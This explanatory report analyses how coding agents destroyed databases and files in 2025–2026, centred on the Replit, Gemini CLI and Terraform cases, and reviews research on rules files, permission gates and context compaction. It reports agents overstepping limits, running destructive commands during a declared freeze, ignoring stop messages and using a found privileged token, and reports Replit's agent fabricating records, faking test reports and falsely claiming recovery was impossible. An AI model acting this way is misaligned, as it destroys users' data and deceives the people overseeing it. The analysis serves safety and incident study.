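# Why coding agents deleted databases and files in 2025: misclassified actions, mistaken beliefs or permission settings

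## How an agent's command comes to delete data, and three explanations of the failure

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on a computer, choosing each step based on the results of the last. In the second half of 2025, several widely used agents destroyed live data or their users' files, in one case after the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. There are three competing explanations. The first is that the agent, or the software around it, misjudged what kind of action it was about to take. The second is that the agent was wrong about what it was acting on. The third is that the permission settings were at fault because they let the command run without anyone looking at it.

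Anthropic describes the work of its coding agent, Claude Code, as a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying the result. If the user asks it to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The model by itself can only produce text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into tool calls, which are single actions such as a shell command or a file edit, and feeds the results back to the model. At the command line, the agent can do anything its user can do, including delete data.

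Whether a deletion matters depends on which database it affects. A production database serves a live application and holds real customers' records. A development or test database is a separate copy that programmers use to try things out, and wiping it is routine. The same command can wipe either one, and often the only difference is an address in a settings file. Teams sometimes declare a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code or the live system. Fortune's (2025) story on the Replit deletion described the freeze there as a measure to protect production systems.

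### The cases of 2025

Six cases became public. The dates and most of the details for Replit, Gemini CLI and Antigravity come from the AI Incident Database entries *SaaStr*, *Incident 1178* and *Incident 1433* (2026), and Fortune gives the size of the Replit loss. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from one another, describes the October bug report against Claude Code, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the command behind the December loss. Accounts of the Kiro case conflict. The Standard relays a Financial Times report of a 13-hour interruption in mid-December, while Amazon calls the event brief, says it affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and blames a misconfigured role, not AI.

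| Date (2025) | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Replit | Records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies |
| 21 July | Google Gemini CLI | All but one of the files the agent moved |
| 21 October (bug report) | Claude Code | The user's own files on an Ubuntu system |
| 27 November | Google Antigravity | The contents of an entire D: drive |
| December | Claude Code | Most of the files on a user's Mac |
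| Mid-December | Amazon Kiro | Use of AWS Cost Explorer in one region |

Gemini CLI overwrote files rather than deleting them. The effect on the user is the same, and overwriting may be the more common accident. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents mishandled files, and found harmful writes in 44 percent and deletions in 39 percent. In 42 percent, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on.

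No attacker appears in the public accounts of these six cases. Attacks by third parties, such as instructions planted in a web page for the agent to follow, are a separate subject, because the command then serves the attacker's purpose and the obvious remedy is to keep the attacker's text from steering the agent. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, also reserve the term "safety failure" for events without an adversary. Leaving attacks out excludes fewer incidents than the attention they get from security researchers might suggest. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, catalogued 72 agent incidents that did real-world harm. Sixty-two had no attacker, and only two involved planted instructions. The most common harm was loss of data.

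### From the instruction to the loss

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a web shop tells an agent that the tests have become slow and that it should clear out the old orders, meaning those in the test database. This instruction goes into the model's context window, the text the model works from at any moment, along with the project's standing rules and the rest of the session. When the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. A prohibition the owner typed early in the session can therefore disappear from the context window.

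The agent now has to find the orders. It reads a database address in a settings file and proceeds as if the address led to the test copy. This is its target belief, meaning whatever it treats as true, in its commands and messages, about the thing they act on. ("Belief" here doesn't imply an inner life.) The belief is false, because last week the owner replaced the address with the production database's while investigating a bug and forgot to change it back.

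The agent writes the command `npm run db:reset`. It runs a project script that drops every table in whatever database the address points to, then creates empty ones. Nothing in the command refers to orders or production, and a reader who has never opened the script could only guess at its effect.

Before the command runs, the model and the harness can each classify it by whether it destroys anything, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the user authorized it. The model may work through these questions in its own text or skip them. The harness usually uses cruder methods. Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` for listing a folder, which it runs without a prompt. It checks other commands against rules that the user has written or saved, which match the command's wording. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing everything after `devbox run` also allows `devbox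 run rm -rf .`, where `rm -rf` deletes folders and their contents without confirmation. In the shop, a similar rule treats every npm script as routine, including the reset.

What follows from a label depends on the permission mode, the setting that decides which actions run without asking the user. Claude Code has several, which Anthropic documents at length:

- Manual mode stops before most file edits, shell commands and network access.
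- The "accept edits" mode lets the agent edit files unasked, and also delete and move them, as long as it stays inside the working folder.
- Auto mode has a second model review actions and block the risky ones.
- A mode named bypassPermissions skips the prompts almost entirely. Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines where the agent can do no damage.

When a mode requires approval, the user sees a prompt that shows the command with a short description and offers a choice of yes, no, and usually a yes that also covers similar commands in future. For shell commands, Claude Code saves that last answer as a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. Approving a harmless command this way can therefore let a different one run weeks later without a prompt.

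A gate is a check outside the model that can stop or pause an action. An instruction to the model is not a gate, however firmly the user words it. According to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. The shop's owner has chosen a middle setting, under which routine commands run and destructive ones wait for approval. The gate works as designed, and it lets the reset through because the reset is labeled "routine".

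The script finishes in a second or two and prints the same success message it would have printed on the test copy. If the shop has a backup, it can restore the orders. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that these checkpoints don't cover databases and other remote systems.

### Three counterfactual questions

Each of the three explanations amounts to a claim that the data would have survived if one thing had been different. That makes it possible to put them as questions:

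- Classification: with the agent's beliefs and the user's settings unchanged, would the right label have stopped the action?
- Belief: would the agent have issued the command had it known the true state of its target?
- Permission: would the product's default setting have paused or refused the command?

For the web shop, all three answers are yes. If the harness had labelled the reset as destructive, the owner's setting would have held it for approval. If the agent had known that the address led to the live shop, it would probably have asked first or looked for the test database. If the product asks before every shell command by default, keeping that default would also have paused the reset. People who blame the label, the false belief or the owner's settings are therefore all correct, but they can keep arguing as long as each thinks the others are denying their point.

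The answers would change if the owner had switched off every check. The model could then accurately write that the command will wipe the production database, and the harness would still run it and delete the orders. A correct label prevents the deletion only if a check acts on it or the model itself drops the command, and the owner can't be sure the model will. In this version, the answer to the classification question is no, or at best "it depends on the model", and the permission question matters most.

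The agent might instead have known that the address led to production, but thought "the old orders" included real ones. In that case it misclassified the action, because it was wrong about what the owner had authorized. Knowing more about the database would not have prevented the deletion, so a mistaken belief about the database doesn't explain it.

Misclassification can be hard to separate from mistaken belief, because an agent labels an action according to what it believes. An agent that mistakes the production database for a test copy will label the reset as harmless, which is reasonable given that belief. "The right label" in the first question therefore means the one that a checker who knew the true facts would attach. Sometimes the checker only needs to know what the script does, such as dropping every table, whatever database it runs on. In other cases the checker must also know what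 the target is, and then improving the classifier and giving the agent better information are nearly the same remedy.

Default permission settings change, so each deletion has to be compared with the default that applied at the time. Earlier versions of Claude Code started sessions in Manual mode, and on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. A deletion from October 2025 therefore has to be compared with the older default, which asked the user. Asking is also a weaker safeguard than refusing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are presumably for harmless commands, but the figure suggests that many people click through without reading. A yes to the third question means that somebody would have had a chance to stop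 the command, though they might not have taken it.

People also use the word "permission" to mean both an agent's permission mode and what an account can access. In the Kiro case, an Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the tool by default requests authorization before taking any action, which describes a permission mode. The spokesperson also said that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, which concerns what the engineer's account could access. An account with broad access is dangerous under any mode once someone has approved the command.

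Incident catalogues mostly omit this kind of analysis. Wang and colleagues assign each incident a single root cause, the one "closest to the agent's decision", so deleting the wrong database counts as a wrong target even if the task was unclear. This is sensible for counting incidents, but it hides the overlap between causes. They had another model relabel the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels, and it chose the same root cause in 55. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, but incidents with two or three causes would also produce disagreement.

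Answering the questions for a real case requires evidence about what would have happened under different conditions, and nobody can rerun the original incident. The available evidence consists of the command log, if the user published it, the product's settings and documented defaults, and later experiments that rebuild an incident with and without the suspected cause. The confessions that several of these agents produced afterwards are weak evidence of their reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, and in the tests of *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the model that named its own bias most fluently was also the most biased.

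## A code freeze stated only in words: the Replit deletion of July 2025

The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database wrote one of these confessions, and the press quoted it widely. That confession is the only source for several of the best-known details. To explain the deletion, one has to separate what the agent wrote about itself from what Lemkin saw and what the company admitted.

Replit runs a website where people describe the app they want and an agent writes the code, runs it and publishes the result. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. On 11 July 2025 he began posting on X about his attempt to build a working app on Replit within 30 days. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

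### The trial and the deletion

Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that by the fourth day of the trial, well before the deletion, the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs, producing fake reports, and writing invented people into the company's actual database. So a week into the trial, it was already clear that the agent could change live data and would do so unasked.

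Lemkin responded with written rules. The file replit.md held standing instructions for the agent, and Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* prints two of them as the agent later quoted them. One was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and the other required the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin also declared a "code and action freeze".

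heise's *Artificial intelligence* reconstructs the next steps from his screenshots. The agent reported that the database "appears empty". It then ran `npm run db:push`, conventionally the name of a script that changes a database's structure to match the definitions in the app's code, and which can drop tables in the process. Lemkin announced the loss on Friday 18 July. Gil counts that as day 8 of the trial, while Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* makes it day 9.

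Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed that it had. It said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, according to The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025). By then the false statement had spread, and Hackaday had reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Lemkin called the agent's statement a lie, but SaaStr's own account also offers a more mundane explanation: the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model without that documentation can easily produce a confident but wrong answer about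 backups.

### Who vouches for what

In a post on X quoted by Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He also acknowledged users' complaints about code freezes. In the posts quoted in the press, he didn't mention the command, the apparently empty database or any reason for the agent's behavior. He promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened, which suggests that Replit did not yet know when it apologized.

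The accounts of the rule, the freeze and the successful restoration come from Lemkin's statements and screenshots, while those of the command and the panic come from the agent. The record counts seem to come from the agent too, since Tom's Hardware attributes them to it. SaaStr later repeats them as fact, perhaps after checking them against the restored data.

Some of the agent's statements are better evidence than others. According to heise, the agent made its remark about an empty database before the confession, so nobody had yet asked it to explain itself. Lemkin could check the agent's quotation from replit.md against the file. The agent's agreement that it had broken a freeze is much weaker evidence, because Lemkin had already mentioned the freeze, the deletion and the missing permission in his question.

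Lemkin's famous remark in a LinkedIn video, "I told it 11 times in ALL CAPS DON'T DO IT," probably doesn't refer to the database deletion. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) sets the remark beside code changes he had forbidden. The Economic Times places it after the 4,000 fictional users and the faked test results. SaaStr connects the eleven warnings with the freeze, but with unauthorized code changes made during it. None of the three accounts ties the warnings to the database command, so it would be wrong to say that Lemkin told the agent eleven times not to delete his data. A blanket ban on changes did cover the database, but such a ban leaves the agent to recognize that a given command is a change.

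Sceptics questioned other parts of the account too. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin had published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events, that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built pet project, and that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback he had believed impossible. heise reports that Lemkin himself said the data was real but the app was a demo, though he estimated the loss at about 100 hours of work. These are fair points about the extent of the harm, but the missing prompts matter more for the cause, since one of them might have contained a request that the agent took as permission. None of this contradicts Masad's admission that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

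### Why the freeze did not bind

Conventional software teams usually enforce a code freeze with a lock, such as a setting that rejects new releases until someone turns it off. Lemkin wrote that Replit and similar apps offer no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke his again seconds after he posted the complaint.

Without a lock, the freeze is text in the model's context window. Developers train models to follow instructions, and the models usually do, but a written prohibition only makes some outputs less likely and cannot block them.

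Other text in the input can make the same continuations more likely. Lemkin wanted a working app, and an app whose database seems empty looks broken. Updating the database structure is a common fix, and the agent had presumably made many such updates in the preceding days. The request for a working app therefore made the command more likely, while the freeze made it less likely. Which effect is stronger depends on the wording, the model and everything else in the input, and the user can't predict it.

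The prohibition may also disappear when the agent replaces a long conversation with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, blamed compaction for a deletion in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction", as she put it in a comment quoted by Willison. It then deleted her mail until she ran to the computer to stop it.

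Yue was not certain of the cause. Before the incident she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her screenshots show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent carried on. Compaction doesn't easily explain this, because those messages were new. The program may not yet have passed them to the model, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

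Experiments confirm that summaries lose prohibitions. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) that closely resembles Yue's, the summary drops the user's condition and restates the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summarizers kept an average of only 17 percent of users' constraints on the test suite from *Lost in Context Compaction*. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and storing them apart from the summary preserved most of them.

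*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found smaller losses in agents working on long tasks. The agents had lost about one of three rules after the first compaction and about two in total after the tenth. They retained the goal and their progress because they could re-read their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

Compaction is a doubtful explanation for the Replit case because Lemkin's rule was in a file and the agent could quote it afterwards. If he declared the freeze only in conversation, a summary might have left it out at some point in 100 hours of work, but nothing published shows this happened.

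Even if a freeze instruction stays in the model's input, the harness can't enforce it, because it has no field that records the freeze. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* when they tried to detect broken rules automatically from records of agents' actions. Their system caught a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one. Many of the misses depended on information, such as a user's authorization, that existed only in ordinary sentences. When they changed the harness to record such information as structured data, the figure rose to 79.8 percent. Their system checks actions afterward, but a gate that decides whether to allow an action beforehand would also need structured data, such as a freeze setting it could check.

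### Four agents, one rules file and a gate

In October 2026 the independent researcher Sandeep Dhuri compared written rules directly with a gate. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents small projects to work on, after depositing the hypotheses and analysis code. Some runs had a 278-word rules file, while others had no rules file or a neutral file of similar length with no checkable rules. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source agent that here used a DeepSeek model. Dhuri switched off all their permission prompts to measure the effect of the file by itself.

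Every agent except Gemini CLI, whose prepaid credit ran out, was also tested on four boundaries. In one test, the agent's access token had expired or belonged to the wrong environment, a more powerful token was in a nearby file, and the documentation described a destructive administrative command. The other three boundaries were an endpoint that refused the agent's request, an instruction planted in material the agent had to read, and a recommendation to install an invented software package. For each test, the rules file contained an extra rule about that boundary. In all but the package test, a filter that used no model blocked and logged forbidden requests before they reached the mock service.

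Each cell in the table gives the number of runs, out of 15, in which an agent sent a forbidden request at a boundary that had a gate.

| Boundary | No file, gate on | Rules file, gate on | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused endpoint | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive command | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Planted instruction | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With the gate on, agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. No destructive command succeeded in any condition, because the mock service rejected those that reached it.

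Dhuri drew no conclusion about whether the rules file changes what agents do at a boundary, because the experiment had only 15 runs per condition and the registered plan required 20. The plan was to test agents with and without the file, both with the gate and without it. A mistake in the script kept the gate on in every run, so nobody knows how often the agents would have got through without it. The difference between runs with and without the file, three attempts against two, is no evidence either way. The tasks were also short, so the results are little guide to whether agents still follow a rule after a week of conversation.

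In one run, OpenCode had the rules file and still sent seven requests to the destructive command, all of which the gate refused. In its closing message, it correctly said that the rules file required a second operator to confirm such a command, and that it didn't have this confirmation. Replit's agent similarly quoted replit.md after the deletion, so an agent that can cite a rule has evidently not always applied it.

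Another comparison favors the file. Without it, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found, and did so in all five of its runs at the destructive boundary. With the file, the agent tried to use such a token once, but the gate stopped it, so none reached the service. Five runs are too few to prove an effect, but they suggest that text can influence an agent even though it can't force the agent to comply.

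Dhuri also came across a conflict between instructions. One line of the file required certain operations to demand an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognize a repeated request. Another line required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified, and the tasks didn't mention such keys. Three agents followed the tasks, but Codex CLI followed the rule about keys, and its average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it. Both readings are defensible. A user who types "no changes" in one place and "get this working" in another creates a similar conflict, which agents may resolve differently.

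Dhuri cites a more direct comparison from earlier work on ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 percent with those checks and 67.0 percent when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

### The three questions applied to Replit

As far as anyone can tell, the default setting let the command run, and Lemkin's choice of settings was not the cause. No published account mentions him switching off a prompt or abandoning a stricter default. SaaStr complained that Replit had no mode in which he could discuss the app without risking changes to it.

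At the time, Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, heise reports. A reply in *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, publicly explained that the platform did not directly allow separate databases. Lemkin didn't know this, and when SaaStr asks whether that was its own fault, it answers that it had never imagined the databases would be the same.

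This complicates the question about belief, because the user was mistaken about which database was which. An agent that believed it was working on the development database would have been right, and it would still have destroyed the live records.

The agent may have mistakenly believed the database was empty. If so, updating its structure would have seemed to put nothing at risk, and knowing about the roughly 2,400 records might have stopped the agent. It is unclear why the database looked empty. A query may have failed or been run in the wrong place. Or an earlier step may have already removed the data, in which case the agent blamed the wrong command in its confession. Masad's statement doesn't rule this out. The belief would explain only why the command might have seemed safe, not why the agent ran it during a freeze that prohibited it even on an empty database.

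Misclassification remains plausible because developers often update a database's structure while building an app, and the agent could have treated the command as routine maintenance rather than a "change". To classify it correctly, the agent only had to recognize that the command would alter something during a freeze, without predicting that records would be lost. But no technical control would have blocked the command even if the agent had classified it correctly, so the freeze depended on the agent's compliance, and by then it had a poor record of obeying Lemkin.

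The shared database is the best-supported cause because the evidence for it doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about itself. It is also the only cause whose removal would have protected the live records whether the agent misread the database, misclassified the command or ignored the rule.

### What Replit changed

Masad's main remedy was to give apps separate development and production databases, which Replit began doing over the weekend after the deletion. He said the change would prevent such a loss "categorically". It restricts the agent's access to live data and doesn't depend on the agent making fewer mistakes. It doesn't protect the app's code, which Lemkin's freeze also covered.

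The second remedy was a planning-only mode, in which users could talk with the agent without putting their code at risk. This remedy implies that the fault was a missing permission setting. If the agent can't make changes in this mode, it doesn't matter whether it obeys an instruction not to. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it amounted to a real freeze. The doubt seems justified, because users have to leave the mode to get any work done, and protecting everything else under the freeze then depends again on the agent obeying instructions.

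Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation so that it could tell users about rollbacks. This access would have corrected the agent's false belief about recovery and spared Lemkin the wrong answer after the deletion, but it would not have prevented the deletion.

None of these measures is meant to make the agent better at judging commands. Lemkin was satisfied enough to keep using Replit, and SaaStr later reported that he had built more than ten production apps in 125 days.

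Under the stricter permissions described in Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database at all, and for most apps it can inspect live data only through a read-only copy. Replit still has to classify changes when the user publishes an update, because changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database then carry over to production. Replit flags those that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. But if the user has renamed a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the live data in that column is lost.

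## What the agent believed about its target: Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Replit's agent may have mistaken a full database for an empty one, but the only evidence is a single remark. A loss on 21 July 2025, three days after Lemkin's, provides better evidence of a mistaken belief because the user published a log of his conversation with Gemini CLI.

The user was Anuraag Gupta, product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which relays a Mashable story, quotes him as a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", meaning he described what he wanted and let a model write the code. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reports that he was comparing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, with Claude Code.

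### From a missing folder to missing files

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there to "anuraag_xyz project", a folder that didn't exist yet. A copy of a long Hacker News discussion on frontpage preserves the request and the most important command. Together with WinBuzzer's report, it gives this sequence:

1. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was running in. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
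2. It ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, to make the new one beside the current one.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The star stands for every file in the current folder, and the two dots for the folder one level up.
4. It noticed that the subfolders were still there, because the star doesn't cover folders, and tried to move them separately.
5. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. He asked the agent to undo the moves, and that failed too.

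The agent then wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. The original folder was empty by this point.

Gupta's explanation for the loss is that the Windows `move` command does two jobs. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If nothing of that name exists, the command treats the name as a new name for the file. Suppose a folder holds `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and an agent moves each in turn to `..\project`, which it wrongly takes to be a folder:

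| Command | What `project` is afterwards | Contents lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\project` | A file with the contents of `a.txt` | None |
| `move b.txt ..\project` | A file with the contents of `b.txt` | `a.txt` |
| `move c.txt ..\project` | A file with the contents of `c.txt` | `a.txt`, `b.txt` |

The second and third moves overwrite a file only if no confirmation prompt interrupts them. If the folder had existed, the same three commands would have put three intact files in it.

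### Why the explanation is in dispute

Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and had used AI to help write the analysis. Several commenters on frontpage thought the analysis was wrong.

One problem is that the agent ran a single command for all the files rather than one per file. The commenter layer8 says that Windows rejects such a command with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another, llm_nerd, says that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. These accounts conflict, but under either one the files would not have overwritten one another. layer8 adds that `move` normally asks before replacing a file but doesn't when run from a batch file, which may be how the agent issued its commands.

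If Gupta's explanation is right, one file named "anuraag_xyz project" should also have been left on the desktop, but clippyplz, who went through the log, says the desktop listing shows no such file. The often repeated claim that the last file survived therefore seems to be deduced from Gupta's theory, not based on anyone finding the file.

The effect of `move` also depends on the shell. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes the log as a PowerShell conversation, but the Windows test that one commenter posted appears to come from the older Command Prompt. PowerShell has its own version of `move` with different rules, so unless the commands in the log went through the same shell as the test, the test doesn't establish what happened to Gupta's files.

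Among other commenters, gwynforthewyn suspected that `mkdir` failed because the new folder was outside the area where the agent was allowed to work. daxfohl wondered whether the software around the model had removed the files from their old location and then failed to write them to the new one. A commenter in a separate forum thread, *Another AI fail*, objected that moving files to a missing folder should produce an error and leave the files alone. On Linux, that is true when one command moves several files, but moving a single file renames it there too.

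So the overwriting theory describes something that can happen with single files, and it probably doesn't describe exactly what happened to Gupta. The case for a false belief needs less. The agent issued the moves as though the folder were there, it hadn't looked, and Gupta couldn't find the folder afterwards. Had the agent known that the folder was missing, it would almost certainly have tried to create it again before moving anything. (If daxfohl is right, a second attempt might not have saved the files, but nobody has produced evidence for that guess.)

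What Gupta approved is less clear. WinBuzzer, Slashdot and the AI Incident Database don't mention which commands he confirmed, or whether he had turned confirmation off. Gemini CLI's documentation describes users approving tools that modify files, so he may well have seen a prompt before the move. The prompt would have shown a command to move his files to the folder he had named. A user who knew no Windows commands would have had no reason to refuse it, and even an expert would have had one only if they suspected that the previous step had failed.

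### How a false belief lasts

A model's only information about the disk is the text of earlier commands and their output in its context window. If that text suggests that a folder exists, the model will usually write its next command as if it does.

An agent can misjudge what a command did because it never receives the output. On frontpage, the user gpm reports seeing coding tools that didn't detect whether a terminal command had failed, and others that cut the output so short that it was useless. Another commenter describes Claude missing the output of its own tests, taking a pass for a failure, and rewriting code that already worked. Gupta's case would belong in this group if Gemini's explanation, "failed silently", is correct, but that is the agent's guess about its own mistake.

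An agent can also misread an error message. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyzed 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents and called one type of mistake a false-premise error. In its example, an agent tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights. The command failed with `sudo: not found`, which means the program isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, switched to a folder under `/tmp`, and kept using `sudo` in its commands.

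Once the mistake is in the record, later steps may never test it. Gupta's agent found the subfolders still in place, which was consistent with its belief that the new folder existed, because `move *` leaves subfolders behind whether or not the destination exists. The agent got clear evidence against that belief only when it tried to take files back out of the new folder, since moving files to a missing folder doesn't reliably reveal that it's missing, while trying to read from it does.

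Agents commonly check too late. *Failure as a Process* also describes what agents do once a run can no longer succeed, including running verification commands that can't change the outcome.

Edits to a single file can fail in the same way. Many agents change a file by naming a passage to replace, and the tool rejects the edit if the passage isn't there. A rejection means that the agent's idea of the file differs from the file on disk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a user report of Gemini CLI responding to such a rejection by silently rewriting the whole file, with incorrect or incomplete content. A commenter on frontpage says that GitHub Copilot garbled a file, announced that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, and then no longer had enough of the original in its context to do so.

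A Slashdot reader points out that shell scripts have long made the same mistake. A script tries to enter a folder that doesn't exist, carries on after the failure, and deletes everything in the folder it is already in. A programmer can fix the script once, but an agent writes a new sequence of commands every time.

### Reading the state back, and what it costs

WinBuzzer reports that Gupta proposed a "read-after-write" check, in which the agent follows every command that changes something with another that checks the result. In his case, the agent would have listed the parent folder after running `mkdir` and moved the files only if "anuraag_xyz project" appeared there as a folder.

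Checking each change roughly doubles the number of commands, and each extra command adds a wait and a charge for the model's time. The results also take up room in the context window, so compaction happens sooner. Confirming that a folder exists takes one line of output, but confirming that an edit left a long file intact means reading the file again. But harnesses such as Claude Code run simple listing commands without asking for permission, so the checks needn't interrupt the user.

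An agent could make fewer checks by confirming that a step worked only when the next step would do damage if it hadn't. Failing to create a folder is harmless in itself, so the check becomes worthwhile when the agent is about to put files in the folder.

An agent can also guard against a missing folder without an extra tool call, by writing the move command so that it fails if the folder doesn't exist. It can join the two steps as `mkdir X && move ...`, which runs the move only if `mkdir` reports success. It can also end the destination with a backslash, which marks it as a folder. The commenter fireattack tried this on Windows with a missing folder and got a message that the path couldn't be found and no files had been moved. On Linux, the `-t` option of `mv` has the same effect because it accepts only a folder as the destination. But as fireattack says, nobody can be sure that the model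 will write the command this way, so the harness would have to require it to ensure the protection.

To check a move, an agent must also be able to read the destination. During the session, Gemini CLI repeatedly told Gupta that it could see only inside the project folder, and it later gave this limit as the reason it couldn't search for the lost files. Yet it had sent them to a destination outside that folder. If an agent can write to places it can't read, it can do damage that it can't detect. Refusing the move would therefore have been safer, whether or not the destination folder existed.

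### The right command on the wrong record

Everything the agent deleted at DataTalks.Club in February 2026 did exist, so listing a folder would not have prevented the deletion. Alexey Grigorev, who founded this community for people learning data engineering, was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records what it manages in a state file and uses that record to decide what to create or delete.

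In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev writes that Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month. He had also recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the production system as nonexistent and began building it again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says the plan listed about a hundred new items when he expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the work had started before he could react, and he then stopped it.

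He then told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. According to Rootly, he explicitly told it not to touch production and said he wanted to see the list first. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new items with the old. The agent unpacked it, and Grigorev didn't notice that the old state file, which described the production system, had replaced the current one.

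Some duplicates were awkward to remove individually, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. It reasoned that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it run. The command deleted the database, network and servers of a platform holding two and a half years of students' work. Amazon restored the work a day later.

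Fortune (2026) says the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That explains the duplicates, but the missing file alone had led only to some unwanted servers. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) says that the agent ran the command against a stale state file. The file was older than the one it replaced, but its age did no harm. It listed the production system correctly, which is why the command could delete that system. The false belief was that Terraform was still reading the other file.

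There were therefore two different false beliefs that evening. The first was that no production system existed, as Terraform's record implied. Gupta's agent made the opposite mistake, believing that a folder existed when it did not. A lookup can settle whether something exists, and in Grigorev's case the length of the plan revealed the mistake within minutes.

The second mistake was about the target's identity. The infrastructure existed and the command worked as documented, but Grigorev wanted to delete different infrastructure. Checking that the target existed would not have caught this. The agent has to compare the target with what the user meant to delete, which it can't learn from the target alone.

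Kaya and colleagues found the same mistake in an experiment. Valkey, a database program, opens every connection in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 of the 57 trials in which agents lost data on Valkey, the agent meant to empty the staging copy, used for testing, but emptied production instead. The command these agents used doesn't name a database and clears whichever one the connection is in.

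Similarly, `terraform destroy` takes its targets from a file. The agent had already listed the duplicates, and that list seems to have been correct, since production was still intact when the agent stopped deleting them one at a time. But the destroy command did not use the list. Unlike Gupta's agent, this one had the decisive event in its own record, because it had unpacked the archive itself, but it apparently failed to connect that event with the command that followed.

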